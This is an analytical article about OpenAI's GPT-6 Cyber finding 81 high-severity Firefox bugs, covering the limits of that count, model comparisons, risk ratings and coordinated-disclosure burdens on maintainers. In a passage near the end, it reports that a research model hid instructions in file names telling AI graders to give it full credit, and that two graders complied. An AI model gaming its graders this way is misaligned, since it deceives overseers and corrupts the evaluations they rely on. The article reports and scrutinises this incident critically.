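Some of the 81 fixes may have come out in Firefox 160 or 161, so updating to Firefox 159 didn't guarantee having them all. Since 24 November, users have needed at least Firefox 161 to have all the fixes in the table, and organisations on an extended release have needed at least ESR 153.8 or 115.46. Administrators who approve each update before it reaches their staff now have to do so every two weeks, or more often if they also use the regular version.

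People who get Firefox from a Linux distribution may have to wait longer, because the distribution's maintainers prepare their own package first. On 19 November, OffSeq published a page about the garbage collector bug that told users of openEuler, a distribution for servers and other professional uses, to upgrade to a package based on ESR 153.7. That was 23 days after Mozilla released Firefox 159 and nine days after it released ESR 153.7. Even with automatic updates on, an openEuler administrator could still have lacked that package when Mozilla's own users already had the fix.

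## What the count of 81 measures

OpenAI states that all 81 bugs are real, that nobody had reported them before, and that Mozilla rated each one high. Even if this is true, the count doesn't show how many of the bugs an attacker could have used, whether GPT-6 Cyber is better than Anthropic's models, or how many bugs are left in Firefox.

### From a bug to a takeover

It takes different evidence to show that a bug exists, that it is serious, that an attacker can exploit it, and that the exploit escapes the sandbox. A bug may not be serious, a serious bug may be impossible to exploit, and an exploit may leave the attacker confined to the sandbox.

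| Claim about a bug | What would show it | Public evidence for the 81 |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | A test case that triggers it | OpenAI says it gave Mozilla reproducible tests |
| It is of high severity | Mozilla's rating | OpenAI reports this rating for all 81, and Mozilla's advisories confirm it for the six probable matches |
| An attacker can exploit it | A working exploit | None |
| It can be part of a full takeover | A chain that starts with a web page and ends outside the sandbox | None |

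The count establishes that the bugs exist and that Mozilla considers them serious. The high-severity rating also implies that normal browsing can trigger them, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Neither the count nor the rating establishes what an attacker could do after triggering one.

A high-severity bug may not be enough by itself to take over a computer, as an example from Chrome shows. In its August post on Daybreak, OpenAI describes a flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber found in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The compiler left out a safety check, which could let an attacker read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. V8's heap sandbox limits this kind of damage, and an attacker generally needs a second vulnerability to get past it. The model found one of those too, but an attacker with both would still need a way out of the browser's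 outer sandbox.

Some of the 81 Firefox bugs might work together in a chain, but the number of possible chains depends on how many bugs there are of each kind. Mozilla's high rating covers both bugs confined to the content process and bugs that escape from it. If all 81 were confined to the content process, no two would make a full chain. If 75 were confined to it and six were sandbox escapes, there would be 75 × 6 = 450 possible pairs, though many would not work in practice. Mozilla could break all 450 by fixing only the six escapes. An attacker might also combine one of the 81 with a bug elsewhere, such as in the operating system.

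The number of exploitable bugs also depends on who is trying to exploit them. In March, Particle.news' *Claude Opus 4.6 Uncovers 22 Firefox Flaws, Including 14 High-Severity* concluded that AI was good at finding bugs but poor at producing real-world exploits. By October, Ament and colleagues had shown that a model anyone can download could build working attacks from Firefox's public fixes and one unpublished bug. A bug that no model can exploit today may be exploitable in six months, which is a good reason to fix it without waiting for proof that it can be exploited.

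### Why the batches don't rank the models

The 22 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 found and the 271 that Claude Mythos Preview found include bugs below high severity, so a fairer comparison with the 81 counts only the high-severity ones.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the search | Anthropic | Mozilla | OpenAI |
| Fixes began to reach users | February 2026 | April 2026 | probably October 2026 |
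| Rated high | 14 | 180 | 81 |
| Rated moderate or low | 8 | 91 | not published |
| Length of the search | two weeks | not published | not published |

In Anthropic's two batches, 64% and 66% of the vulnerabilities were high-severity. If the share was similar for OpenAI's, GPT-6 Cyber found about 125 vulnerabilities in all. This is a rough guess, because OpenAI's researchers may have focused on serious bugs or not reported the others.

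Even the high-severity counts aren't fully comparable. During the year, Mozilla changed how it separates critical bugs from high ones, so some bugs it rated high in the autumn might have had a different rating in February. The three searches also covered different code with different tools. Mozilla's engineers, for example, could use restricted bug reports to choose targets, unlike OpenAI's researchers, who couldn't see them.

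OpenAI's benchmark results show that a change of set-up can reverse the order of two models. GPT-5.6-Cyber's ExploitGym score in November was lower than its predecessor's in June, but when OpenAI ran both models on a new internal version of the test in August, the newer model did better. The same can happen when models search for vulnerabilities in a browser, especially one that changes every day.

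The biggest problem is that GPT-6 Cyber searched Firefox after Mozilla had fixed hundreds of bugs. To see the effect, suppose a browser has 200 easy bugs and 100 hard ones. Model A finds 80% of the easy bugs and 10% of the hard ones, and the developers fix everything it finds. Model B, which finds 90% of easy bugs and 50% of hard ones, then searches the same browser.

| | Easy bugs | Hard bugs | Total |
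|---|---|---|---|
| In the browser at first | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Found by model A | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Left for model B | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Found by model B | 36 | 45 | 81 |
| Left after both searches | 4 | 45 | 49 |

Model B finds fewer than half as many bugs as model A, although it is much stronger. If it had gone first, it would have found 230 bugs, 180 easy and 50 hard.

The example doesn't show that GPT-6 Cyber is stronger than Mythos Preview, because a weaker model could also find 81 bugs if someone spent ten times as much on the search or pointed it at code that nobody had examined. Ranking the two would require knowing the effort behind each batch or having both models search the same version of Firefox.

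### Many bugs left, or a model that sees deeper?

People have inspected and tested Firefox's code for years, and Shao says AI models can still find new vulnerabilities in it. By the autumn, AI models had also been searching it for months. One explanation for the 81 vulnerabilities is that Firefox still has so many bugs that any capable search will find more. Another is that earlier models had found most of the bugs they could, and GPT-6 Cyber found bugs that they couldn't.

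Both may be partly true, but Mozilla's best response depends on which is closer to the truth. If older models could still find many of the remaining bugs, attackers could find them too, using models that anyone can download, so Mozilla should search as much of the code as it can with the models it has. If only the newest models can find those bugs, early access to new models helps protect Firefox, but Mozilla has to search the browser again each time a better one appears.

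Knowing how old the bugs are and which code earlier models had searched would help to decide between these explanations. An old bug in a file that no model had searched suggests that many more remain. The best evidence for a deeper layer of bugs would be an old bug in a file that Mythos Preview had searched thoroughly, especially if Mythos Preview still missed it in several new attempts.

Overlap between models would be even more useful, because it allows an estimate of how many bugs remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count how many of the next catch have marks. For bugs, the estimate is

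total number of bugs ≈ (bugs found by model A × bugs found by model B) ÷ bugs found by both.

If one model finds 100 bugs, another finds 80, and 40 are the same, the estimated total is 200. If only eight are the same, it is 1,000. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all bugs are equally easy to find. But two models will probably both find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

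The published batches can't provide this number. Mozilla had already fixed most of the bugs found earlier, so GPT-6 Cyber couldn't find them again. OpenAI's total also includes only previously unknown bugs. The 30 re-rated issues don't help either, since the model may not have found them by itself. Mozilla could get a proper estimate by having several models search the same old version of Firefox and comparing their findings, including duplicates.

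Mozilla could also compare what the models find for the same money. Suppose it spent $50,000 on each of two models searching the same version of Firefox. If the older model found 35 serious bugs and the newer one found 40, that version would still contain many bugs that the older model could find. If the older model found only three, the newer one would be finding bugs that the older one could hardly find.

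The evidence so far slightly favours a large remaining supply of bugs. The six probable matches in Firefox 158 are familiar types of bug, and the first 20 entries in that advisory include 14 other high-severity bugs from Mozilla and outside researchers. But Mozilla also uses the newest models, so the bugs it found may be just as well hidden. Even a familiar type of bug can be very hard to find if it appears only after a long series of unusual steps. Well-hidden bugs of familiar types would fit Bobby Holley's prediction, reported by SecurityWeek, that future models won't find entirely new forms of vulnerability.

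### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical under its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards those abilities require. This rating is unrelated to the critical rating Mozilla gives some bugs.

Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. The first is to find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened (specially defended), critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them, using tools but no human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The level below, High, covers models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

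GPT-6 Cyber is based on GPT-6 Astra, which already had the Critical rating when it came out in September. Extra security training was unlikely to make the model safe enough for a lower rating.

The main outside evidence comes from Irregular, which tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite (38%), compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol (15%). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that these challenges have no predefined route to an exploit, so the model has to find its own. Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to Astra, so the results are probably a fair guide to both.

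Other results seem to conflict with the rating, whose definition is entirely about hardened systems. Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges, and Riley reports that neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges.

One possible explanation is that "fully hardened" is a stricter standard than the framework's "hardened". OpenAI may also have chosen the higher rating as a precaution, because a model that failed a test might succeed with more time or better tools. In either case, the rating is a judgement about where to set the threshold, and the public test results don't settle it.

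OpenAI has other evidence that bears more directly on exploitation than the Firefox work does. Most important are the 948 Linux exploits, 588 of which used previously unknown flaws, according to Shao. The Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, in *Компанія OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), describes several further results:

- GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, a test OpenAI built from vulnerabilities in GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins, which many companies use to store code, manage data and automate software development. Astra refused all of the tasks, so the comparison between the two shows a difference in willingness more than in ability.
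- With other OpenAI models, it helped to develop exploits for a critical vulnerability in Brotli, a widely used compression library. The exploits showed that an attacker could run code remotely in affected programs.
- In controlled tests of OpenAI's own infrastructure, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several vulnerabilities to break out of small virtual machines. Escaping a virtual machine is a similar problem to escaping a browser's sandbox.

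The Firefox result is good evidence that the model can find serious vulnerabilities in a hardened real-world system, which is part of the framework's first route to Critical. But that route also requires the model to produce working exploits and to operate without human help. OpenAI hasn't published exploits for the 81 bugs or said how much of the work its researchers did.

The rating of the previous model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, suggests that finding many vulnerabilities isn't enough for OpenAI to rate a model Critical. By August, GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 vulnerabilities in an operating system kernel, three critical ones in a popular database, and an exploit chain that let an untrusted app gain greater control of a phone. OpenAI still rated it High, because its improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on specialised tasks fell short of the Critical threshold. During the preview of the GPT-5.6 models,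 OpenAI said its tests suggested they were better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. If GPT-6 Cyber had found the 81 Firefox bugs but been no better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at exploiting vulnerabilities, it might well have been rated High too.

### Reactions to the announcement

Bot Mutiny stresses that OpenAI's figures come from its own tests and that the published sources don't establish whether they hold elsewhere. This warning is fair for the exploit counts and the tests of whether the model stays within its limits, but it is too sceptical about Firefox, because Mozilla, an outside company, rated the bugs and has shipped fixes for many of them. Mozilla's advisories don't yet account for all 81, but they show that OpenAI reported several real and serious bugs.

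Ravie Lakshmanan of The Hacker News compares OpenAI's promise that the model will stay within its limits with three recent incidents in which OpenAI's models misbehaved. In July, a research model hid instructions in file names telling AI graders to give it full credit, and two of the three graders did. A model that cheats on its tests could also make its security findings look better than they are.

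That casts little doubt on whether the Firefox bugs exist, because Mozilla's engineers can run the test cases themselves. Severity is easier to exaggerate. A persuasive report could make an unlikely attack sound practical, particularly to an engineer with dozens of other reports to read. Mozilla made the final decision on the severity of the 81, but it may not have for the 30 re-rated issues, so those deserve closer scrutiny. OpenAI is aware of the general problem and has an internal test that scores models partly on how accurately they judge the severity of the bugs they find.

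OpenAI also has a commercial reason to publish its most impressive numbers and leave out the rejected reports. Shao describes security as an important part of the company's plan to sell more to businesses, in a market that the research firm Gartner expects to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the previous year's figure. The 81 bugs are still real, but buyers have reason to ask for the missing figures before choosing a product based on that count.

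Security professionals who use the models may care more about how much time they save than how many vulnerabilities they find. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI published his comment in its August post, so it is a customer's endorsement of the previous model, not an independent test of GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI hasn't said how much time its researchers saved on Firefox.

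## How bug reports in large batches work for Mozilla and for smaller projects

OpenAI announced the 81 Firefox vulnerabilities without listing them. Withholding details at first is normal under coordinated disclosure, the usual way of reporting security bugs. The finder tells the software's maker privately, the maker releases a fix, and the technical details follow once users have had time to install it. Many finders also set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish even if there is no fix. Without one, a maker could ignore the report and its users might never learn they were at risk.

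This system works well when a finder reports bugs one at a time. If someone sends dozens at once, all the deadlines fall on the same day. The maker also has to look at every report before it knows which bugs are most urgent, which are duplicates, and which share a cause and need only one fix.

Suppose each report in a batch of 81 takes two hours to confirm and another six to fix and test, for a total of 648 hours. These times are invented, and a hard browser bug can take far longer. If 100 people share the work equally, each has less than a day's work. The table shows roughly how many of the 81 reports one person could finish before the deadline.

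| Deadline | One full-time developer (40 hours a week) | One volunteer (five hours a week) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 64 | 8 |
| 60 days | 43 | 5 |
| 30 days | 21 | 3 |

A batch of reports also makes it harder for an open-source project to keep bugs secret. If the project publishes several fixes to one component within a few days, an attacker may guess that the component has more bugs.

### Shorter deadlines

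The laboratories and Google disagree about how long a software maker should get to fix a bug. Google's Project Zero has long given makers 90 days, plus 30 more for users to install the fix. On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team was dropping the extra 30 days, because attackers can now work out a bug from its fix almost immediately. The team will also shorten the 90 days in two steps. Anthropic announced its own shorter deadlines three days later.

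| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None fixed | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high severity and 45 for the rest | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Large batches | No specific rule | Tries to agree on a pace with the maintainer first | No specific rule |
| Checks before sending | A security engineer reviews every report | A person reviews most reports, with exceptions | The team sets its own quality standards |
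| Publication | Usually only with the maker's consent | Full details generally 30 days after a fix under the new policy | At the deadline, fixed or not |

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the 90-day window was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same bug in the meantime. Anthropic no longer believes this because it sees more bugs being rediscovered independently as models improve. A longer deadline now also gives attackers more time to find the bug.

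OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is more lenient. OpenAI normally waits for the maker's permission to publish, but may publish without it, for example if attackers are using the bug or the maker isn't making a serious effort to fix it. Unless the two companies agreed otherwise, Mozilla therefore had no fixed deadline for the 81 vulnerabilities. The policy may change, as OpenAI was asking maintainers and researchers in October 2026 how long disclosure windows should be (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

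Even Mozilla might find a 30-day deadline difficult, because its older guidance allows up to six weeks for a high-severity bug, which is 12 days longer. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the developer is making progress, which would just cover those 12 days.

Software makers raised several objections when Project Zero consulted them about shortening its deadline. If it did so abruptly, it would publish bugs they had not yet fixed. They might also fix Project Zero's bugs before more dangerous ones reported by people who had set no deadline, and some might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline gradually. A deadline is more likely to delay fixes for more dangerous bugs when reports arrive in large batches, since 81 reports with the same deadline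 could keep a whole team from working on anything else.

Anthropic gives software makers more time to fix less serious bugs, while Project Zero gives them the same time regardless of severity. Silvanovich argues that a bug's severity affects how much harm it can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but the expected harm depends on both, and a maker with too few people still has to choose which bugs to fix first. Anthropic's approach seems better for large batches because it leaves some room to start with the worst ones.

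Agreeing on a pace also has a drawback. If Anthropic has 100 bugs and the maintainer can handle ten a month, the maintainer won't hear about the last ones for most of a year, and someone else with a similar model may find them in the meantime. Sending everything at once at least lets the maintainer choose what to fix first, which is what Mozilla wanted when it encouraged Anthropic to report in bulk.

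Findings also have to wait for human review. Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that its models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without this outside review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. If 6% of those 3,225 reports were also wrong, maintainers had to identify about 190 false reports themselves.

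### What makes a report useful

Each part of a good report saves the maintainer a different piece of work.

| Part of the report | Work it saves |
|---|---|
| Test case | Recreating the conditions that trigger the bug, or judging from a description whether it exists |
| Cause | Tracing the failure back from the crash to the faulty code |
| Severity argument | Working out who could trigger the bug and what they would gain |
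| Suggested fix | Writing the first version of a repair |

OpenAI's reports typically also name the affected versions, which helps maintainers who support old releases. Where feasible, OpenAI includes an environment in which the test case runs, so maintainers can reproduce the crash without installing the right software themselves.

The test case matters most because a computer can check it. A severity argument is harder to check. The security company Trail of Bits warns in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that models rate everything as critical unless given explicit guidance. If every report in a batch is rated critical, the ratings don't help the maintainer decide where to start.

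Projects can reduce this problem by publishing a threat model, a description of the attacks their software should withstand. For example, if a program crashes when it reads a damaged settings file, the crash is an ordinary bug when only the user can edit that file, but an attacker might be able to exploit it when the program downloads the file from the internet. A model can't always determine from the code which case applies. Trail of Bits found that the security documentation of PyCA, which maintains cryptography software for Python, dramatically reduced false positives. Writing a threat model takes time, but the project can reuse it for every later report.

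Removing duplicates is easier. Trail of Bits says that even simple AI tools do it well by comparing new reports with open ones, especially if the reports identify the affected lines of code.

### Why a person should check the suggested fix

A fix can make a test case pass without removing the bug. Suppose a video player keeps using a frame after releasing the frame's memory, and the test case triggers this by closing the tab. A model suggests checking whether the tab is still open before using the frame. The test case no longer crashes the browser, but a page might cause the same error by switching to another video. The proper fix would keep the frame in memory until the player finishes with it.

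A reviewer who knows the code is more likely to notice the second route. The reviewer also has to consider whether the fix slows the program, breaks something that other code relies on, or fails in older versions. The project will have to maintain the new code for years, even if whoever suggested it never returns.

Models can help with this review too. After researchers found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, OpenAI proposed a procedure for such cases in which responders use strong models to look for ways around the proposed fix and for related bugs. In the video example, that search might well find the second route. But a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the fix is complete, and it does little to show whether the maintainers want the code.

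In *Bugmageddon?*, Hendrix and Faler (2026) mention suspicions that hurried patching contributed to a series of technology outages in November 2026. If it did, that would be a reason to test any fix properly before releasing it, which is harder with a large batch because there is less time for testing. It wouldn't show that AI-written fixes are worse than human ones.

### Projects without Mozilla's resources

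Mozilla has paid security staff, its own bug-finding pipeline and early access to strong models, and it still had to pull engineers from other work. Few open-source projects could do the same. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year.

That figure suggests that in most of these projects, a handful of people would have to deal with a large batch while also keeping the software working, answering users and reviewing everyone else's changes. The figure doesn't show how many of the developers work for free, and a small project may also have less code to search. In *Patch the Planet*, written for HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports, Sherrets and Singh say that automated tools have made it easier to file a report than to confirm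 one.

One of the best-known complaints about poor reports is a July 2025 blog post, "Death by a thousand slops", by Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl. Curl is a program and code library that much other software uses to transfer data. "Slop" is a common insult for careless AI-generated material. A false report can take longer to deal with than a real one, because the maintainer keeps looking for a bug that isn't there.

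Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) links to Stenberg's post as an example of how things used to be, and says maintainers now receive high-quality reports. Its example of the improvement comes from a Linux kernel mailing list, so it doesn't show that reports to curl improved. But curl joined OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme in June 2026, so its maintainers were evidently willing to work with AI-assisted reports if experienced engineers checked them first.

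Better reports don't give projects more people to fix the bugs. In a May 2026 update quoted on longform.social, Anthropic wrote that several maintainers were severely short of capacity and that some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Three months earlier, Mozilla had asked Anthropic to do the opposite.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the dashboard's figures in May, which makes it possible to see what happened next.

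| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Some of the reports were only days old in November, and Anthropic may not know about every patch. Maintainers also don't intend to fix some of the bugs. Even so, projects were clearly receiving reports much faster than they were releasing fixes.

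Anthropic offers a faster route called OSS Scanner, which periodically scans a project's code at no charge and sends the project the findings without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service to projects that already keep up with their verified high-severity and critical reports. This is sensible, but the projects with the fewest people, which may need help most, have to wait for the slower route.

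### Patch the Planet

OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet on 22 June 2026 to give maintainers help from engineers as well as bug reports. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the process begins with a conversation with the maintainers about what they need. Trail of Bits engineers then search the code with OpenAI's models and check every security finding before they submit it. They reproduce the bug, compare it with the project's documentation and threat model, remove duplicates and reassess the severity. They also write patches if the maintainers want them. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the bugs.

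The first sprint lasted five days, covered 19 projects, including curl, Python and the Go programming language, and turned up hundreds of issues. Trail of Bits opened 64 public pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and the projects had accepted 37 of them by the launch. It also filed 51 public issues, and maintainers had closed 19 of them with a fix.

These totals don't count vulnerabilities, because some of the pull requests added tests, new features or automatic security checks, and many of the vulnerabilities were still private. The results show that a project can quickly absorb a lot of AI-assisted work when the people who send it also do much of the checking and repair.

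Good reports can be all that maintainers need if they have time to write the fixes. Trail of Bits privately reported a group of problems in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, including that it could send login details to the wrong site. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours, seven of them in a five-hour period.

The models also saved the engineers time in searching for bugs. GPT-5.5-Cyber set up a complete fuzzing system for a heavily reviewed C library in under a day. Trail of Bits estimates that the same work would have taken one of its experts two to three weeks. The company believed that most of the effort now went into confirming the bugs, rating them and getting a good patch accepted.

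Maintainers quoted by Trail of Bits praised the reports. One said they were the best the project had received that year because they had a correct test case, a clear explanation and an accurate account of the impact. Trail of Bits presumably chose the most favourable comments, but Mozilla had liked the same qualities in Anthropic's reports.

This approach probably cannot reach most projects. Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organisation to the initial effort, with dozens of engineers working on 19 projects. More than 30 projects had signed up by the launch, and others were on a waiting list. Anthropic's reports alone had reached 680 projects by November. Models may take over more of the checking, but until they can do it reliably, someone has to pay skilled people to do it.

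### Who should get the strongest models first

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit access to their strongest security models. Supporters argue that a model that finds a bug for a defender can find the same bug for an attacker, so defenders should have it first. Their best example is Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to find and fix hundreds of bugs months before anyone could download GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that later built attacks from Firefox's public fixes.

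A company can also share a model's findings without giving others direct access to the model. Anthropic's Claude Security scans customers' code with a newer model, Mythos 5, and returns the findings and suggested fixes, according to SecurityWeek. Customers can't instruct the model to attack someone else.

Critics object that the laboratory then decides whose software becomes safer first. A major browser maker is an obvious choice, but a small library used in thousands of other programs may be just as important and much easier to overlook. Anthropic's early rules for Project Glasswing made this worse by requiring partners to keep their findings within the programme. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that US lawmakers feared such limits would hinder wider defence, and that Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive.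 According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic changed the rules in May so that partners could share findings, tools and code with outsiders, including open-source maintainers, if they followed responsible disclosure standards.

Evidence from the autumn suggests that the head start is also getting shorter. The security company Calif found one of the two serious PHP flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post of 21 October acknowledges that another company, Wiz, independently found both. Anthropic's reason for shortening its deadlines was that others increasingly rediscover the same bugs. Once attackers have comparable models, restricting access mainly hurts defenders who are still waiting for permission.

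Critics can also point to the long queue at Anthropic. Of the 37,966 possible vulnerabilities on its November dashboard, about 28,000 had neither gone through outside review nor been reported directly to maintainers. The security company VulnCheck had warned in the summer, when the list was shorter, that attackers might find and exploit some of the bugs before Anthropic reported them. Maintainers with access to the model could search their own code instead of waiting.

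But access would do little for a project that can't fix the bugs it already knows about. It would be most useful to organisations that have enough engineers to act on the findings but aren't prominent enough to get an early invitation. The smallest projects need someone to fix the bugs, or money to pay for the work. Anthropic has put $35 million in Claude credits into a fund for organisations that help open-source maintainers. The news site TNW (2026) lists patching live vulnerabilities among the fund's purposes, but the credits don't pay for maintainers' time.

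OpenAI wrote in June that advanced defensive tools should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few", but it first released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers. It plans a wider release within weeks, which is a reasonable compromise if it also helps projects that don't have the staff to qualify or to use the model well.

The procedure OpenAI proposed after the PHP flaws gives outsiders more say over information about individual bugs. The criteria for early notice are an organisation's role in protecting others, how much time it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. A company that hosts many websites might hear about a flaw early so that it can block attacks before the fix comes out. The software's maintainers make the final decision. OpenAI could use similar criteria for access to its models, but at present it decides for itself who may use GPT-6 Cyber.
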